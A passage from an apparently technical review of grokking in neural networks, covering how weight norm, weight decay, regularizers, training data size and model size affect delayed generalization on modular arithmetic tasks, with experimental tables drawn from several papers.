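Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay. They consider a homogeneous network whose output is zero at the start, and train it by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its starting weights are $\alpha$ times a fixed list of numbers $\bar\theta$, and the decay $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the network switches near time

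$$t\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

At any fixed fraction (below 1) of that time, the network makes the same predictions as a linear model trained on the initial features. Slightly after that time, the weights meet the necessary conditions for a very different solution. In regression, that solution is the smallest set of weights that fits the data. In classification, it is the set of weights with the largest margin for its size. The margin is the amount by which the network favors the right answer on its least certain training example.

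Weight decay causes the switch by shrinking the weights. During the first phase, it hardly changes their direction, so they stay close to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta$. The output is then $(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L$ times the output of the same weights at scale 1. While that factor is large, tiny changes in the weights' direction are enough to fit the data, and training stays lazy. The factor falls to 1 when $t=\ln\alpha/\lambda$. From then on, the network can keep fitting the data only by changing that direction substantially, which also changes its features.

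Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of scale by training a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of $10^{-4}$. At standard scale, training accuracy reached 100% within $10^6$ steps, and held-out accuracy jumped at around $10^7$. Raising the scale toward 100 delayed the jump. According to the formula, a scale of 100 should add $\ln(100)/10^{-4}\approx46{,}000$ units of time, or 23 million steps at that learning rate. The formula describes how the delay grows with scale but predicts the total delay poorly, since it gives zero at standard scale ($\alpha=1$), where the network still grokked.

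The match was rough in a second experiment, where the task was to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The scale was 10, the learning rate was 0.1 and the decay was $10^{-4}$. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps. The theory predicts that the lazy solution puts a zero in every unknown entry, which is useless. Held-out loss fell sharply only after about a million steps, whereas the formula gives 230,000.

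The theorem also applies only to smooth networks. This excludes networks that use ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Lyu and colleagues used ReLU for modular addition. The best late solution must meet the conditions the theorem guarantees, but training can meet them without finding that solution.

The theorem also does not imply that the late solution is better. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a classifier whose weights are differences of squares. Early in training it relies on many features, and later it tends to rely on only a few. When the correct answer depended on only 3 of 100,000 features, the classifier grokked from 256 examples. When the answer depended on many features at once and a wide gap separated the two classes, the classifier reached 100% held-out accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Lyu and colleagues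 call this "misgrokking". A late switch is thus a change in which solutions the training procedure favors, and whether it helps depends on the task.

### Separating the two accounts

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish between the two accounts because larger starting weights both raise the norm and make training lazier. Both accounts can be true of the same run if the starting weights are large and there is some weight decay. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), for example, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then slowly reduces the norm while the network continues to fit its data.

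A network can grok without its norm falling. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, using 90% of the table, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked and its norm rose. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction under Adam without weight decay, where the norm increased continuously. These results conflict with the account of late generalization as a move to a smaller norm, but are consistent with late feature learning, which allows the norm to rise or fall.

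Weight decay may still be necessary for grokking in a reasonable time under some conditions. When Lyu and colleagues removed it from their modular addition run, held-out accuracy climbed from near zero to 100% between times $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$. They reached such times by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Kumar and colleagues needed only a few thousand epochs without weight decay. They used squared error where Lyu and colleagues used cross-entropy, but they also trained on a much larger share of a much smaller table, so the choice of loss may not fully explain the difference.

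Changing the output scale while keeping the starting weights fixed also favors the lazy account, though less decisively than it first appears. The norm account could still hold, because a network with a smaller output multiplier needs larger weights to produce the same answers, so the good band may shift up to include the starting weights. The experiment therefore rules out a fixed critical norm, but not one that depends on the output scale.

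Some observations support the norm account. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of equal width grokked at similar norms, with an average root-mean-square weight of 0.0219 (standard deviation 0.0032). They interpret this as a threshold below which the generalizing solution becomes accessible. But the finding doesn't show that the norm has to fall this low for a network to grok.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm fixed. Their two-layer network for addition modulo 59, with a weight decay of 1, normally grokked at a norm of about 54.6. They rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value, with these median times to 90% held-out accuracy:

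| Norm held at | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 0.85 times the usual value | 1,492 |
| The usual value | 4,077 |
| 1.15 times | 13,426 |
| 1.30 times | 27,925 |

The network grokked at all of these norms, so it does not have to pass through the usual value to grok. A higher norm made grokking much slower. If the runs had stopped at 20,000 steps, the network with the highest norm would have appeared not to generalize at all.

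The time to generalize depended on the weight norm during training, not at the start. Rescaling the weights once by up to 30% in either direction, then letting them train freely, changed that time by no more than about 15%. Starting with small weights didn't help, because the norm returned to its usual path. This is consistent with *Omnigrok*, where the transformer's norm stayed small throughout training. It suggests that, in arithmetic with strong weight decay, starting with small weights has little effect unless something also keeps them small.

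A follow-up experiment suggests why a high norm delays generalization. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, held the norm 15% above its usual value and divided the network's outputs by a constant before computing the loss. The higher norm alone raised the time to generalize from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Dividing the outputs by 1.5, which brought them back to about their usual size, cut it to 4,700. Matching the usual size exactly would have undone 83% of the added delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. With cross-entropy, most of the norm's effect therefore comes from larger outputs. They make the network very confident on its training examples, which leaves little gradient to learn from. With squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, and the norm had a smaller effect that Truong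 leaves unexplained.

This result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' view that the norm is not fundamental, but overconfidence is a different mechanism from laziness, since a network can be overconfident whether or not its features are changing. The timing of the delay doesn't show whether features are changing, since ridge regression has a similar delay with fixed features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* therefore uses direct measurements of how the features change, together with interventions on them, to tell the two cases apart. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that what others describe as a move from lazy to rich training may simply be a fast process followed by a slow one, as in some chemical reactions.

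Architecture also limits how far these results carry over. Most transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, so the size of the weights feeding into it has little effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that holding the weight norm 15% above its usual value raised the time to generalize from 6,608 steps to 73,966. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights above its usual size at most roughly doubled the time to generalize.

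## Weight decay

In the fixed-norm experiments of Truong and colleagues, the size of the weights during training affected the delay far more than their initial size. Weight decay is the setting that most directly affects the size of the weights during training. Depending on its strength, it can shorten the delay, leave it longer than any practical run, or keep the network from fitting its training data at all.

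### Penalties and decoupled decay

There are two ways to shrink weights during training. One adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient $g$ from the data. The other, decoupled decay, leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The two are identical under plain gradient descent, as in ridge regression.

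Under Adam, an L2 penalty and weight decay differ because Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty term $\lambda w$, by the gradient's recent size. Weights with large gradients therefore shrink less than $\lambda$ suggests. If the data loss has zero gradient for a weight, $\lambda w$ is the entire gradient, and dividing it by its own size gives a step of about $\eta$ whatever $\lambda$ is. AdamW subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ separately, so decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step.

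Papers usually report $\lambda$, but the product $\eta\lambda$ determines how fast the weights shrink. A decay of 1 at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ shrinks them as fast as a decay of 0.1 at $10^{-2}$, so comparing $\lambda$ alone can mislead. Manir and Rupa found a best decay of 0.001 for a multilayer network trained by gradient descent and 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW, and they describe the transformer's decay as 5,000 times stronger. Their learning rates were 0.03 and 0.001, so the products differ by a factor of only 167. The multilayer network also used momentum of 0.9, which makes a penalty act ten times faster, as in Kim's formula, and reduces the factor to about 17.

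The product $\eta\lambda$ determines how fast the weights shrink, but not where they settle. Under gradient descent, they settle when the loss gradient offsets the decay, at $g=-\lambda w$, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports results for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97 with AdamW and with gradient descent, using $\eta=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda=1$ for both. All five AdamW runs memorized their data and then generalized, at about step 1,760 on average. All five gradient descent runs failed to memorize, and their weights shrank almost to zero. The raw gradient was too small to offset that much decay, whereas Adam turns small gradients into steps of ordinary size.

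### The delay law

Once a network has memorized its training data, the gradient of the training loss is small. If we ignore it, only decay acts on the weights, and $t$ steps later their norm is

$$N(t)=N_{\text{mem}}(1-\eta\lambda)^t\approx N_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-\eta\lambda t},$$

where $N_{\text{mem}}$ is the norm at memorization. Suppose the network generalizes when its norm has fallen to some target $N_*$. Solving for the time gives

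$$\Delta T\approx\frac{\ln(N_{\text{mem}}/N_*)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

For a norm ratio of 3, the logarithm is about 1.1. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the delay is then about 1,100 steps with a weight decay of 1, 11,000 with 0.1, and 110,000 with 0.01. The norm ratio matters much less than the weight decay, since raising the ratio from 3 to 9 only doubles the delay.

Both simplifications are questionable. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient never quite vanishes, and it makes the weights larger because larger outputs lower the training loss further. Truong and colleagues' fixed-norm runs also showed that reaching a particular norm is not strictly required. The law may still correctly describe how the delay changes with the settings, which is easy to test.

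### Testing the law on two sweeps

Manir and Rupa varied the decay in a four-layer network and in a one-layer transformer, both learning addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table. They ran three seeds at each setting for up to 400,000 steps. If the delay is proportional to $1/\lambda$, multiplying the two should give a constant. For the multilayer network it nearly does:

| Decay | Seeds that generalized | Mean delay (steps) | Delay × decay |
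|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25.3 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The failures at the two ends have different causes. At a decay of 0.00001, the networks memorized their data, and the law predicts a delay of more than two million steps, over five times the length of the run. At 0.00005, it predicts roughly 440,000 steps, slightly longer than the run, and one seed generalized before the run ended. These runs therefore do not show that weak decay prevents generalization.

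At a weight decay of 0.002, only twice the best value, none of the networks reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. A narrower four-layer network with the same decay and a third of the learning rate also failed in all five runs. This is consistent with the upper limit depending on $\lambda$ rather than $\eta\lambda$, although the networks' different widths make the comparison imperfect. A two-layer network did memorize and generalize at 0.002, so the limit also depends on the architecture.

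The transformer follows the law only at the weak end:

| Decay | Seeds that generalized | Mean delay (steps) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 141,454 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 17,010 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 12,166 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 42,771 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 10,583 |

Raising the weight decay $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the delay by a factor of 5.7, close to the factor of 5 expected from $1/\lambda$ scaling. Above 0.5, the delay no longer followed this scaling. It rose, then fell, and at a decay of 5 it was about seven times what $1/\lambda$ scaling from 0.5 would give.

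When delays vary this much, three seeds are too few to establish Manir and Rupa's claim that 5 is the transformer's best weight decay. Their follow-up doesn't support the claim either. With five seeds, the mean delay at a decay of 5 was 50,800 steps, the same as the five-seed mean at a decay of 1. The follow-up gave more support to the multilayer network's best value, with a five-seed mean delay of 26,800 steps.

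Other experiments found different upper limits on weight decay for the transformer. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, three in ten runs generalized at a decay of 2, and none did at 5. But *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, by the same four researchers, includes three runs at a decay of 2 that generalized at a median of only 1,400 steps. Both papers used one-layer transformers, AdamW, and the same modulus and learning rate, but they differed in the training fraction (50% and 40%) and in the size of the weights at memorization. Probably no single upper limit applies to all setups.

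### Why the law misses the constant

Manir and Rupa also logged the typical size of a weight (the root mean square) in six runs, at the start and at generalization. Putting those values into the delay law gives the number of steps the shrinkage should have taken. The calculation below includes the tenfold speed-up for the networks trained with momentum. GELU is a smoother alternative to the ReLU activation function.

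| Network | Decay | Size at start | Size at generalization | Steps by the law | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, GELU | 0.002 | 0.372 | 0.0695 | 8,400 | 32,000 |
| Four layers, GELU | 0.0005 | 0.209 | 0.0236 | 14,500 | 54,000 |
| Four layers, GELU | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.0225 | 7,400 | 26,000 |
| Four layers, ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.209 | 0.0219 | 15,000 | 180,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0.126 | 0.0254 | 1,600 | 58,000 |
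| Transformer | 5 | 0.120 | 0.0160 | 400 | 12,000 |

Every measured delay is longer than the law predicts, by a factor of 3.5 to 3.8 for the three GELU networks, 12 for the ReLU network, and 30 to 36 for the transformers. Because the factor is nearly constant across the GELU networks, the law correctly predicts the ratios between their delays. The law therefore captures the trend within one kind of network, but the delays it predicts can be too short by more than a factor of 10.

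The norm curves suggest a reason. In all six runs, the norm fell quickly at first and then leveled off, and the network generalized when the norm was near its lowest value. A network can therefore spend much of its delay near its final norm, where weight decay and the loss gradient almost cancel, and the law does not include that gradient.

The activation function also matters in a way the law cannot account for. Manir and Rupa report that the ReLU network was 6.9 times slower than the GELU network, but the two runs they compared used different weight decays. When both used a decay of 0.0005, the ReLU network was 3.3 times slower, even though both networks had shrunk by almost the same ratio.

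These measurements, each from a single run, are also the basis for the proposed norm threshold of about 0.022. The two transformers' norms at generalization differ by more than a third, and the one with stronger weight decay generalized at the lower norm, whereas a fixed threshold would not change with decay. It seems at least as likely that decay largely determines where the norm levels off, and that the networks generalized at similar norms because their norms had leveled off at similar values.

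### Predicting the delay in advance

The sweeps in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* match the law much better. The median time to generalize was 45,550 steps at a decay of 0.097, 23,900 at 0.194 and 7,700 at 0.5, so doubling the decay roughly halved the time. The learning rate had the same effect. At a fixed decay of 1, the medians were 35,600 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 7,000 at $5\times10^{-4}$ and 1,700 at $2\times10^{-3}$, so the median times the learning rate stayed between 3.4 and 3.6.

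The earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, reports a different result. Cutting the learning rate from $2\times10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ raised the mean time from 840 to 100,350 steps, a factor of 119, whereas the law predicts a factor of 20. The paper counts this sweep as confirmation of the law because a straight line in $1/\eta$ accounts for 92% of the variation. But that line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps, so the delay is not proportional to $1/\eta$.

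Both papers use the law to make a forecast once the network has memorized its data. They work with the squared norm $V$, which shrinks at a rate of $2\eta\lambda$ under decay alone, since squaring doubles the exponent. The earlier paper gives this rate as $\eta\lambda$, so it treats its measured rate of $1.41\,\eta\lambda$ as evidence that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage. Compared with the correct rate of $2\eta\lambda$, the shrinkage under AdamW is about 30% slower than under decay alone.

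The earlier method follows $V$ for about 100 steps after memorization and fits an exponential curve that levels off at some floor. The forecast is then

$$\Delta T\approx\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the fitted rate. Over 60 seeds the mean error was 34.6%, and 57 of the 60 forecasts were too long. All 60 runs had the same settings, and their delays varied by only about 19% around the mean. Someone who ignored the norm and always guessed the average delay would have been off by roughly 15%, so on this test the formula was worse than no formula. It would be useful only for settings that nobody has tried, and this test did not include any.

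*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* does test new settings. Its formula is

$$\Delta T\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_*},$$

where $\kappa$ corrects for AdamW and $V_*$ is the squared norm at which held-out accuracy passes 50%. The researchers set $\kappa=0.252$ and $V_*=2{,}501$ from runs with one learning rate, decay and modulus. For a transformer with a squared norm of 11,800 at memorization, a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and a decay of 1, the formula gives about 3,100 steps. Decay alone would need only about 780. (The correction is larger than the 30% above partly because this fit has no floor, so the leveling-off makes the whole decline look slower.)

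| Runs tested | Number | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New learning rates and decays | 26 | 17.7% |
| Also a multilayer network | 34 | 18.0% |
| Also other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

The delays in the first group cover a 41-fold range, and repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so the formula does about as well as one could hope for changes in learning rate and decay. The result for the multilayer network is less impressive than it looks, since four of the runs used to set the constants came from that network. The formula is least accurate when the task changes. Its error was 9.5% for modulus 89 but 46% for 67 and 70% for 53, because smaller tables had a lower $V_*$.

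The correction $\kappa$ also has to be measured, because no one has derived it from Adam's settings. It was 0.24 for the one-layer transformer, 0.21 for the multilayer network, and 0.37 and 0.18 for two versions of a two-layer transformer. The tests include only runs that generalized, so the formula forecasts when a network that groks will do so, but not whether a network will grok.

One of the paper's own experiments counts against a purely norm-based reading. The researchers multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at the moment of memorization. According to the formula, this should have saved about 420 steps. Instead, the median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 353 to an increase of 419. Three pairs of runs are too few to settle the matter, but the result agrees with Truong and colleagues' finding that a single rescaling makes little difference.

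Rescaling the weights alone barely changes a network's answers, so their direction has to change as well. In runs that grokked, the weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorization by the time held-out accuracy rose. On this view, the norm formula works because weight decay turns the weights as it shrinks them.

### Training without decay

Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of changing or removing weight decay in their transformer for addition modulo 113. Without decay, the network memorized its training data and did not grok. Deleting the five frequencies of the rotation algorithm never raised its training loss, which suggests that the algorithm had not begun to form. The paper shows one typical run.

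Their account of the runs with some weight decay contradicts itself. They write that weaker decay slows grokking and stronger decay speeds it up, but then give about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for a decay of 1, and 20,000 for a decay of 3, which is the opposite trend. The caption of the figure plotting these runs matches the written claim: "Less aggressive weight decay leads to slower grokking." The counts for 0.3 and 3 are probably swapped. If so, a tenfold increase in decay made grokking nearly seven times faster, which is consistent with the other sweeps.

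The amount of decay a network needs also depends on the task. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the modulus to 53, the network never generalized at a decay of 1 but did at 5. They suggest that a table of only 2,809 entries is easy to memorize, so it takes stronger decay to make the network learn the general rule instead.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* reports an experiment in which researchers let the network memorize the training data with weight decay on, then switched the decay off. None of the three runs grokked, while all three runs with decay left on did. Without decay, the weight norm grew and the weights changed direction by only about 10°. In three more runs, the researchers held the norm at its value at memorization, and none of these grokked either.

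The frozen runs seem to conflict with the fixed-norm runs of Truong and colleagues, but the difference may be one of degree. The frozen norm was more than twice the norm at which this transformer usually generalizes, while Truong and colleagues went no higher than 1.3 times. Generalization was already much slower at that level, so the frozen networks might have generalized in a much longer run.

### Regularizers other than weight decay

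Weight decay is a form of regularization, which means any method that pushes training toward simpler solutions. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. The network grokked in all three seeds when that share was 20% or 50%. They also tried an $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so favors setting many weights to exactly zero, but it never produced grokking. Their explanation is that the rotation algorithm needs computation spread over many neurons, which dropout and weight decay encourage and an $\ell_1$ penalty discourages.

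That explanation now looks doubtful, because Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, got grokking with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Their two-layer network, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, also grokked with the usual squared penalty and with a penalty on the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank weight matrices (those built from a few simple patterns). The $\ell_1$ penalties that Nanda and colleagues tried may have been too strong. Their weakest had a strength of 1, which pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with a gradient of size 1. In the similar transformer of *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, the loss gradient at memorization had a size of only about 0.05 over all the weights together.

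Notsawo and colleagues also proved a delay law that does not depend on the choice of regularizer. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. If it is small, and if the training loss falls steeply enough around the starting weights, training first fits the data without moving far. The time it then needs to bring the penalty within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest value that still fits the data is proportional to

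$$\frac{d^2}{\eta\beta\,\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the weights at memorization to the nearest solution that minimizes loss and penalty together. The product of learning rate and strength appears in the denominator again, while a squared distance replaces the logarithm of the norm ratio. In their experiments on modular addition, lowering the learning rate or the strength lengthened the delay, as the theorem implies.

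The theorem guarantees a late change, but the change helps only if the regularizer favors a solution that generalizes. Suppose a linear model has fewer training examples than features, and the correct rule uses only a few of those features. An $\ell_1$ penalty can find those few features, and the model groks. Weight decay instead favors the smallest weights that fit the data, which are spread over all the features. According to Notsawo and colleagues, the held-out error still drops abruptly late in training, but the model does not generalize, however large its starting weights.

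With the $\ell_1$ penalty and no weight decay, the ordinary weight norm rose during and after generalization on modular addition, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' network without decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proves that a delay requires the norm to be higher at memorization than after generalization. The proof assumes weight decay drives the change in norm, so it does not cover these runs.

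Delayed generalization does not always require regularization in the loss or the update rule. Power and colleagues' division run and Kumar and colleagues' two-layer networks grokked without any, and other networks have grokked under Adam without weight decay. Notsawo and colleagues found that adding layers to their linear model can make the $\ell_1$ penalty unnecessary, because gradient descent in a deeper model already favors solutions that use few features. A network does need something that keeps changing its weights after it has fitted its data, and the architecture or the optimizer can provide that. In small transformers learning modular addition with AdamW, weight decay usually provides it, and without weight decay most runs would end before the network generalized, if it ever did.

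## The amount of training data

Weight decay moves a network toward a general rule only if the rule takes less weight than memorizing does, which depends on how much data there is to memorize. Power and colleagues found that long delays were typical only near the smallest amount of data from which a network generalized. Later researchers have tried to work out what determines that minimum, but their results are hard to compare, partly because "amount of data" can mean at least four things.

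### Fraction, number, coverage and passes

For a fixed table, the training fraction determines the number of examples, but the two come apart when the size of the table changes. Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on addition with several moduli. With a weight decay of 1, they got these results:

| Modulus | Training fraction | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | Never generalized |
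| 113 | 30% | 3,831 | Grokked |
| 401 | 5% | 8,040 | Never generalized |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | Never generalized |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | Generalized at once |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | Generalized at once |

Neither the fraction nor the number of examples predicts the result on its own. A fraction of 30% led to three different outcomes. For modulus 401, 16,080 examples were too few, although the entire table for modulus 113 has only 12,769 entries.

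Coverage concerns which examples the training set contains. A network can train on many examples and still never see some item in the role that a test question requires. Random samples of an arithmetic table rarely have such gaps. For example, a random 30% of the table for modulus 113 includes each number about 34 times in each position. Gaps are easy to create in tasks built from facts about particular things.

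After $t$ steps with batches of $B$ examples, a model has made $tB/N$ passes, or epochs, over a training set of $N$ examples. With a fixed batch size, doubling the data halves the number of epochs in a given number of steps, so a delay of the same number of epochs takes twice as many steps.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the minimum by comparing the efficiency of two circuits. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that carries out one method of getting from input to answer. It produces logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. An efficient circuit produces large logits from a small weight norm. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient pushes logits and weights up, while weight decay pushes the weights down. When two circuits fit the training data, the network can lower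 its total loss, including the penalty on weights, by strengthening the more efficient one and shrinking the other.

On this account, grokking requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating both circuits as fixed lookup tables and training only their strengths. Held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, and it fell without delay when both circuits learned at the same speed.

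The amount of data matters because it changes the cost of only one circuit. A general rule already gives the right answer for a new training example, so it needs no extra weight. A memorizing circuit has to store the new example. Let $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ be the norm a memorizing circuit needs to reach a given logit on $D$ examples, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ the norm the general rule needs. The critical dataset size is the point where the two are equal:

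$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}})=P_{\text{gen}}.$$

The network should eventually switch from memorizing to generalizing if the dataset is larger than the critical size. With less data, memorizing requires a smaller weight norm than generalizing, so training does not favor the switch. The strength of weight decay does not appear in the equation for the critical size, so it may change how fast the switch happens but should not change the critical size itself.

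To measure the parameter norm that memorizing and generalizing each require, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on so much data that more than 95% of the output came from the rotation algorithm. For logits of a given size, the norm rose with the amount of data in the first group and stayed flat in the second. The norm also varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks could need a smaller norm than generalizing ones. The amount of data at which the two norms are equal therefore differs from run to run.

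### Forgetting the rule, and learning it in part

If this is right, grokking should be reversible. A network that has found the general rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They trained transformers on the full addition table for modulus 113, then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The change from strong to near-zero accuracy was sharp and came at the same subset size for every weight decay they tried. Most of the nine other tasks they tested behaved the same way.

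Networks often lose an ability when they train on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This network had nothing new to learn, because it already answered every remaining example correctly, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the amount of data determines which solution weight decay favors. An earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because they got their network for modulus 53 to generalize by raising weight decay from 1 to 5. But the stronger decay may only have made the switch happen sooner, before the run ended.

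The second prediction was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalize only partly. The theory allows this "semi-grokking" but doesn't require it. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six clearly ended at middling held-out accuracy, with one of the clearest cases at 83%.

The evidence that such mixtures are stable is weaker. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalized fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of their partial cases would also have become complete with more training. They also leave open why the time to generalize grows so steeply as the amount of data shrinks, since efficiency determines which circuit should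 end up dominant but not how long that takes. Their account also relies on weight decay, though they suggest that gradient descent has a similar effect, which would explain grokking without weight decay.

### How firm the threshold is

The size at which generalization stops depends heavily on how researchers look for it. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. All the experiments below used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, a weight decay of 1 and the full training set in every batch:

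| Experiment | Examples | Share of table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 2,554 | 20% | No generalization in 40,000 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,000 | 16% | Full generalization at about 3,500 steps |
| Varma and colleagues, from scratch | 1,532 | 12% | Full generalization at about 18 million steps |
| Varma and colleagues, retraining | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | About 70% accuracy remained |

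A network that fails with 20% of the table in 40,000 steps may therefore just need more steps. The second row is harder to explain, and presumably reflects differences in architecture. The last row shows that the starting point also matters. Retrained networks kept 70% accuracy with about 1,000 examples, while a run from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach it. Varma and colleagues themselves describe a single critical size as an oversimplification.

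The threshold also depends on what the network learns from. *When Data Falls Short* describes generalization as impossible with 25% of the table or less, which is too strong given the runs above, but it also reports that knowledge distillation lets a network generalize with less data and in far fewer steps. The researchers first let a teacher network grok addition modulo 113, then trained a student on addition modulo 107, using the teacher's output probabilities as part of its target. The student generalized quickly with 20% of its own table, but without the teacher it had not generalized after 30,000 steps. A list of probabilities carries more information than a single correct answer, so the number of examples understates how much information the student received.

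### How the gap closes

Above the threshold, more data shortens the delay until it disappears. Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked when trained on 30 to 50% of the table for modulus 113, with shorter delays at higher fractions. From 60% upward, it generalized immediately. Zhu and colleagues found that adding examples cut the time to generalize from about 3,500 steps to 500, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed, as in Power and colleagues' experiments.

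There is no gap when a network trains on a stream of fresh data. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add random five-digit numbers, drawing new ones at every step. There are $10^{10}$ possible pairs, so the network almost never saw one twice. Each batch was in effect a test on unseen data, and training and held-out loss coincided. Memorizing a pair could not lower the loss on later batches, because the pair was unlikely to recur. When they trained the same network on only 700 fixed examples, it grokked. They found the same pattern on two other tasks, with grokking on 512 fixed examples and none on fresh data.

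Training on fresh data removed the gap between training and test performance, but the loss still fell in steep drops as the network learned the separate digits of the answer. A sharp drop in a single-pass training run is therefore not a sign of grokking. How often language model developers repeat their data directly affects whether grokking could occur in their runs.

However, more data does not always speed up generalization. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) distinguishes the critical size from the optimal size, at which a network generalizes in the fewest steps. In one task, small transformers filled in a table of scores that measures how well two short DNA strings line up. They needed the fewest steps to generalize at an intermediate dataset size, and adding more data beyond that slowed them down. But on three-digit multiplication, the number of steps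 fell as the dataset grew and then leveled off.

So and colleagues suggest that small samples contain chance patterns that help networks learn. They tested this on a rule for updating rows of binary cells, in which no single input cell predicts the result if all inputs are equally common. In a small random sample, some cells do predict it slightly, which helps the network start learning. These patterns average out in larger samples. When the researchers deliberately added such patterns back to the training data, networks learned the rule faster, even though the test data had none. They have not shown that this also explains the slowdown on DNA strings.

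### Model size and the race to fit

More data also slows memorization, by an amount that depends on the size of the network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats grokking as a race between generalization and memorization. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on half of the table for modular division and recorded how long each took to reach 99% held-out accuracy. To time memorization alone, they trained the same networks on random data with equal information content.

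One might expect grokking to begin as soon as a network has enough capacity to store its training set. It doesn't. Networks with well over that capacity still generalized without delay, because memorizing took them longer than finding the rule. The researchers fitted two formulas, in passes over the data, for a network with $P$ weights and a modulus $p$:

$$T_{\text{gen}}\approx 8.02\times10^{8}\,p^{-0.452}\,P^{-1.11},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}\approx 2.94\,e^{15.5 f}.$$

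Here $f$ is the share of the network's capacity that the training set would fill if stored example by example, at a measured capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. For modulus 113, the training set holds about 43,300 bits. A network with 100,000 weights has $f=0.55$, and the formulas give about 270 passes to generalize and 15,000 to memorize. With 400,000 weights, $f$ falls to 0.14, somewhat below the range used to fit the memorization formula, and the formulas give about 57 passes to generalize and 25 to memorize. Both processes are faster in the larger network, but memorizing speeds up far more and finishes first, so the network groks.

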